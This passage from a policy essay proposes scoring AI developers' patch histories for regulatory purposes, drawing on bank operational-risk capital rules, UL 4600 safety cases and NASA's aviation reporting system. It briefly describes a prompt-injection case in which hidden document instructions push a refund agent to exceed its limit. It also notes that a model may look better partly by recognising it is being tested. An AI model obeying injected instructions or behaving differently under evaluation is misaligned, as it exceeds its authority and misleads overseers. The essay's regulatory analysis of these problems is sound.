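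The California DMV announced stricter safety criteria for granting permits and broader data-reporting duties in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Permit criteria set in advance could also serve as conditions for return, although a system that has already failed should probably have to show more than a new applicant.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for scoring bypasses of AI models' safeguards. The score would depend on how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and for others to find. A shared scale would help governments decide when to act, and it might have prevented some of the argument in June. The proposal doesn't include a test for the repair, however. A condition for return could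 be that outside testers, given a fixed time and full access to the new safeguards, find no bypass above a stated score on the same scale.

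## How could a patch history decide what a system may do?

A regulator could turn a developer's patch history into a score and use it to decide how widely the developer may offer its system. Published proposals for AI include some of what this would require, such as definitions of failure and a range of consequences. Bank regulation offers the best examples of how to carry a record of failures from one version to the next.

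### Proposals for AI

Banks already have rules for managing models that can be wrong. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) extends them to AI agents, starting from the principle that a bank can control but not eliminate the risk of a bad model. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) objects that these rules assume a model stays stable between reviews, which isn't true of an agent that its developer keeps retraining.

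*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) treats every fix as a new claim that needs its own evidence. Each piece of evidence has an expiry date and a list of the parts of the system it depends on. When the developer changes a part, the evidence may remain valid, need a review or a new test, or become invalid, depending on the size of the change and how much the evidence relied on that part.

In Srivastava's invented example, a customer service agent can issue refunds up to a limit. In 3 of 20 tests, instructions hidden in a document lead it to attempt a larger refund. The developer adds a check on its server, outside the model. The agent still makes the attempts, but none of 60 forced attempts succeeds. Srivastava would then allow only a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, because there is still no evidence from real use. A major change to the model would invalidate the test of the new check.

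This method withdraws credit for good results when the system changes, but it doesn't add up past failures. The method is untested, and Srivastava acknowledges that it doesn't model the effect of many small patches.

### How banks carry old losses forward

Banks hold capital against operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, computer failures, lawsuits and similar events. Under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, ten years of these losses can affect the amount. A bank calculates a basic charge, B, from the size of its business and multiplies it by

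ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8)

L is 15 times the bank's average yearly loss over the past ten years. The multiplier is 0.54 for a bank with no losses, 1 when L equals B, and 1.24 when L is twice B.

A bank can ask its supervisor to exclude a loss that is no longer relevant, but exclusions should be rare. The supervisor considers whether the same cause could arise elsewhere in the bank. The loss must normally stay in the record for a minimum period first, such as three years. A bank that buys another bank also takes on that bank's losses.

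Regulators disagree about how useful this history is. The *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an operational risk association, lists Canada, Switzerland and Singapore among the places that use it. The UK, the EU and Australia set the multiplier at 1 for every bank. The UK regulator proposed this in the Bank of England's *Implementation of the Basel 3.1 standards* (2022). According to ORX, the regulator argued that old losses become less informative as a bank's business changes, and that rare, very large losses don't predict one another well.

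However, Curti and Migueis (2023) found in *The Information Value of Past Losses in Operational Risk* that past losses at US banks help predict future ones, even after accounting for many financial characteristics. Researchers would need complete patch histories to find out whether the same is true of AI developers.

### An illustrative rule

The rule below is an illustration built from these parts, not a published proposal. A regulator would have to test its round numbers against real records.

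A VaR model forecasts a loss every day, so it is clear when it fails. Most AI systems come with no such forecast. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe, and links its claims to measurements with thresholds. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false. Under the illustrative rule, an exception is therefore any breach of a limit that the developer or regulator wrote down in advance, whether or not anyone was hurt.

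The regulator could also require a company to forecast its system's failure rate. Suppose a company claims that its allergy assistant misses an allergen in at most one relevant recipe in 25,000. If the true rate is one in 25,000, the assistant will average two misses in 50,000 relevant recipes. Under the Basel Committee's method, the yellow zone would start at five misses and the red zone at nine. A company could protect itself by claiming a higher failure rate, but the regulator could then restrict the assistant to less risky uses.

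The rule compares exceptions with relevant uses, because counting all requests can make serious failures look negligible. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a "failure budget" that limits weighted failures per 1,000 requests, with a critical failure counting three times as much as a medium one. For the most sensitive uses, such as credit decisions, the limit is one weighted failure per 1,000 requests. A credit system with 100,000 requests a month could therefore have 33 critical failures every month and stay within budget. For a system of that size with one critical and one high-severity failure, the paper reports that 50% of the budget is used, but its formula gives 5%.

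The developer must also record where each count came from. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends that every reliability claim identify the version, the conditions of use and the changes that would require a new assessment.

A minor exception scores one point and a serious one scores two. Disasters are not scored, because no amount of clean use should offset them. Srivastava suggests stopping a system for review after a single completed high-consequence harm, and the illustrative rule does the same.

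Exceptions with the same cause score only once, at the level of the worst one, because six reports of one fault reveal less about the rest of the system than six different faults do. This scoring is more lenient than the bank rule, which counts every exception, so it applies only until the developer learns of the cause. If the developer then leaves the system running unchanged, each further exception scores separately. The regulator also treats exceptions as separate until the developer shows that they share a cause.

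Each time a cause returns after the developer has declared it fixed, it scores double. The developer either misunderstood the cause or didn't test the repair well enough, and both are reasons to doubt its next repair.

As in the operational risk rule for banks, missing records count as failures. A developer that cannot say which version was running, or how many relevant uses there were, gets a point and no credit for clean exposure. The penalty must be large enough that developers don't benefit from hiding a bad record. Under the bank rule, a bank with poor loss data gets a multiplier of at least 1, which could benefit a bank whose actual losses would have led to a higher multiplier, so the Basel Committee lets supervisors require a higher one.

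Points remain after a patch and expire only once the system has had a clean run long enough that it would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if the patch had done nothing. The run can come from ordinary use or from an auditor's tests on cases where the old version still fails. Under Srivastava's idea of listing dependencies, a change to a part that the repair depends on restarts the run, but a small patch elsewhere in the system doesn't.

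The regulator has to show that an exception occurred, and the developer, like a bank under the 1996 rule, has to prove anything that would lower its score. For the most serious failures, Srivastava adds the sensible condition that the team that made a repair cannot also verify it.

The score then determines what the developer may do:

| Score | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Normal use |
| 3 to 5 | Closer monitoring, with monthly figures and access to logs for an auditor |
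| 6 to 11 | Narrower use |
| 12 or more | Withdrawal until the system meets a published condition for return |

Ratiu and colleagues describe a similar range of restrictions for self-driving cars, from lower speeds to limits on where they may drive and, in extreme cases, grounding the fleet. Limits on use have to exclude the situations in which the system failed, as California's closure of its freeways to Waymo did. Serving fewer customers is not enough, because the same failures can still happen, though less often.

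### Two developers with six incidents each

Suppose companies A and B sell allergy assistants to school canteens. In one year, each assistant checks 50,000 recipes that contain an allergen and misses the allergen in six of them. The cooks notice every miss, so all the exceptions are minor.

A shows that all six of its misses happened because the assistant doesn't read the back of double-sided recipe cards. B's six misses each have a different cause. Both companies patch all of these faults at the end of the year. In the next 50,000 relevant recipes, A's fault doesn't recur, but two of B's faults return once each, and B patches them again.

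| Method | A, end of year | B, end of year | A, 50,000 recipes later | B, 50,000 recipes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count that never expires | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Count that restarts at every patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Illustrative rule | 1 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The companies tie on the plain count at the end of the year and differ only slightly later. The restarted count briefly shows B's two new failures, then goes back to zero when B patches them. Under the illustrative rule, A keeps normal use, while B has to accept narrower use. B has ten points, one for each of its six causes and two for each return.

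A's point expires because its clean run is good evidence that its patch worked. If the patch had done nothing, there would be a (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, chance that all six misses would fall in the first half of the 100,000 recipes. The same calculation gives 50% for each of B's four causes that haven't returned, so the clean run is weak evidence for those patches. Each would need 950,000 clean recipes in ordinary use.

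B can clear these points much faster with tests if it has kept the old version. If it finds recipes on which one of these faults makes the old version fail 10% of the time, 29 clean runs of the new version on those recipes are enough.

The companies' records of successful fixes are close. A's only fix has held, as have four of B's first six. Laplace's rule gives A's next fix a 67% chance of holding and B's about 63%. A scores better mainly because it had one fault instead of six, and because that fault was common enough for a clean run to be informative.

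### Does a new model inherit its predecessor's record?

B might replace its model instead of repairing it, and ask for a score of zero. The UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, described earlier, suggest that a new model should not automatically inherit either a good or a bad record. Mythos 5.1 attacked far less often than Mythos 5, so inheriting the full record would probably have made it look worse than it was, even if part of the improvement came from recognising the test. But GPT-6 Astra attacked much more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, so inheriting a good record from GPT-5.5 would have been misleading.

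For the same problem in engineering, *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) recommends starting from the old system's reliability and asking experts how much the changes have probably altered it. The uncertainty about the changes is often greater than any uncertainty the old data can remove. Treating data from both systems as if they came from one system makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

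A regulator could split the old model's record in two. Points for faults would pass provisionally to the new model, and each would lapse once the new model passed withheld tests that the old one fails. Points for failed repairs would stay with the company, since mostly the same people will repair the new model. Those points could lapse as the company's later fixes hold.

Six of B's ten points are for faults and four are for failed repairs. If B's new model passes the tests for all six faults, it starts with four points, which means closer monitoring instead of narrower use. B therefore gains from replacing a bad model but doesn't get a clean record. The tests from the old record don't cover faults that only the new model has, so the new model also needs clean exposure of its own.

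Many products run on another company's model. A fault in the model's weights should go on the model's record and count against every product that uses the model, unless the product has a safeguard shown to stop the failure. A fault in a product's own instructions should count only against that product. If one developer buys another, it should take over the acquired developer's record, as banks do when they buy other banks. Otherwise, a developer's record could be erased through a sale.

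### Would developers stop reporting failures?

If every report adds points, developers have a reason to report less. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) warn that companies that see audits as hostile may deceive the auditor or make the smallest patch that will pass. They want auditors to report safety failures even when the developer fixed them before release. They also consider it a warning sign if a developer has reported no failures of its own before the audit.

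Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. Pilots and others report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in another way, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person reported the mistake to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, accidents or crimes, or anyone the FAA has found to have committed another violation in the previous five years.

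An AI regulator could also waive the fine for an exception that the developer reports promptly, but still record its normal points. An exception that the developer hid would score triple points. Employees could report near misses to an independent body, which would remove names so that other developers could learn from the reports.

Anonymous reports cannot go into a patch history, because a patch history has to identify the system. The number of voluntary reports also doesn't show how common a problem is. And so few companies develop the most advanced models that readers might guess which one an anonymous report came from.

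A bigger difficulty is that the only trace of an AI failure may be in the developer's own logs, whereas pilots know that someone else, such as an air traffic controller, may have noticed their mistake. If a developer is confident that nobody else will find out, tripling the points won't persuade it to report. Regulators would need some independent access to logs, or a way to protect employees who report what their company has hidden.

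### Other objections

Developers may complain that a lasting record punishes them for faults they have already repaired. The illustrative rule mostly avoids this when a fault was common, because a good repair soon clears the points and leaving the fault in place is worse for the developer. The rule works badly for rare faults. If B cannot reproduce a fault that occurred once, it needs 19 years of clean use at its current rate to clear the points, even if the patch was perfect. The regulator could let such points expire after three years, but it would then forgive the fault without evidence that it is gone.

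Counting failures does little to prevent catastrophes, because the first failure may be the catastrophe. UL 4600 therefore requires developers to track leading indicators as well as past events. These indicators, such as unexpected activations of a backup safety system, can give a warning before a serious loss. Ratiu and colleagues would also check for losses that none of the indicators predicted, as a sign that the indicators are inadequate.

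Research on banks gives some support to this approach. Curti and Migueis (2016) found in *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses* that a bank's past losses, especially their frequency, help predict its exposure to very large ones. But an AI system might behave well in everyday use and cause great harm only when it gets an unusual opportunity, so a low score should never be enough on its own to permit a use in which one failure could kill many people.

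Developers will also argue about what counts as one cause, and they have a lot to gain. If the regulator had treated A's six misses as separate faults, A would have had six points at the end of the year and kept all six after its clean run, because each fault would have occurred only once. B could describe its six faults as a single cause, "trouble with unusual recipes". It would then have one point at the end of the year, and five points instead of ten after the two returns.

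Under a broad description, any later failure of that kind counts as a return and scores two points instead of one, but B would need five more failures before it lost its advantage. The regulator could ask the developer to put the one suspected fault back into the repaired system and show that all six failures reappear. This is practical when the fault is in a separate part, such as the program that reads recipe cards. It is much harder after retraining, which can change many behaviours at once.

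New developers have no record, so giving them a score of zero would treat a lack of evidence as a good record. The operational risk rule avoids this by giving a bank without five years of good-quality loss data a multiplier of 1, rather than the 0.54 a bank with no losses gets. An AI regulator could similarly start new developers at three points and let them earn a lower score through clean use.

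Alternatively, a newcomer could start with the average score for similar products. The US bank capital proposal of March 2026 is a loose precedent. It would lower the capital charge for activities with historically low operational risk, such as investment management, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026).

Either starting point favours established companies, because a company with a hundred times as many users collects clean exposure a hundred times as fast. Auditors' tests can reduce this advantage but can't replace real use. A starting score of three is better than B's ten, so B's owners could close the company and open another to get the better score. To prevent that, the regulator would have to trace the new company's owners, staff and software back to the old one.
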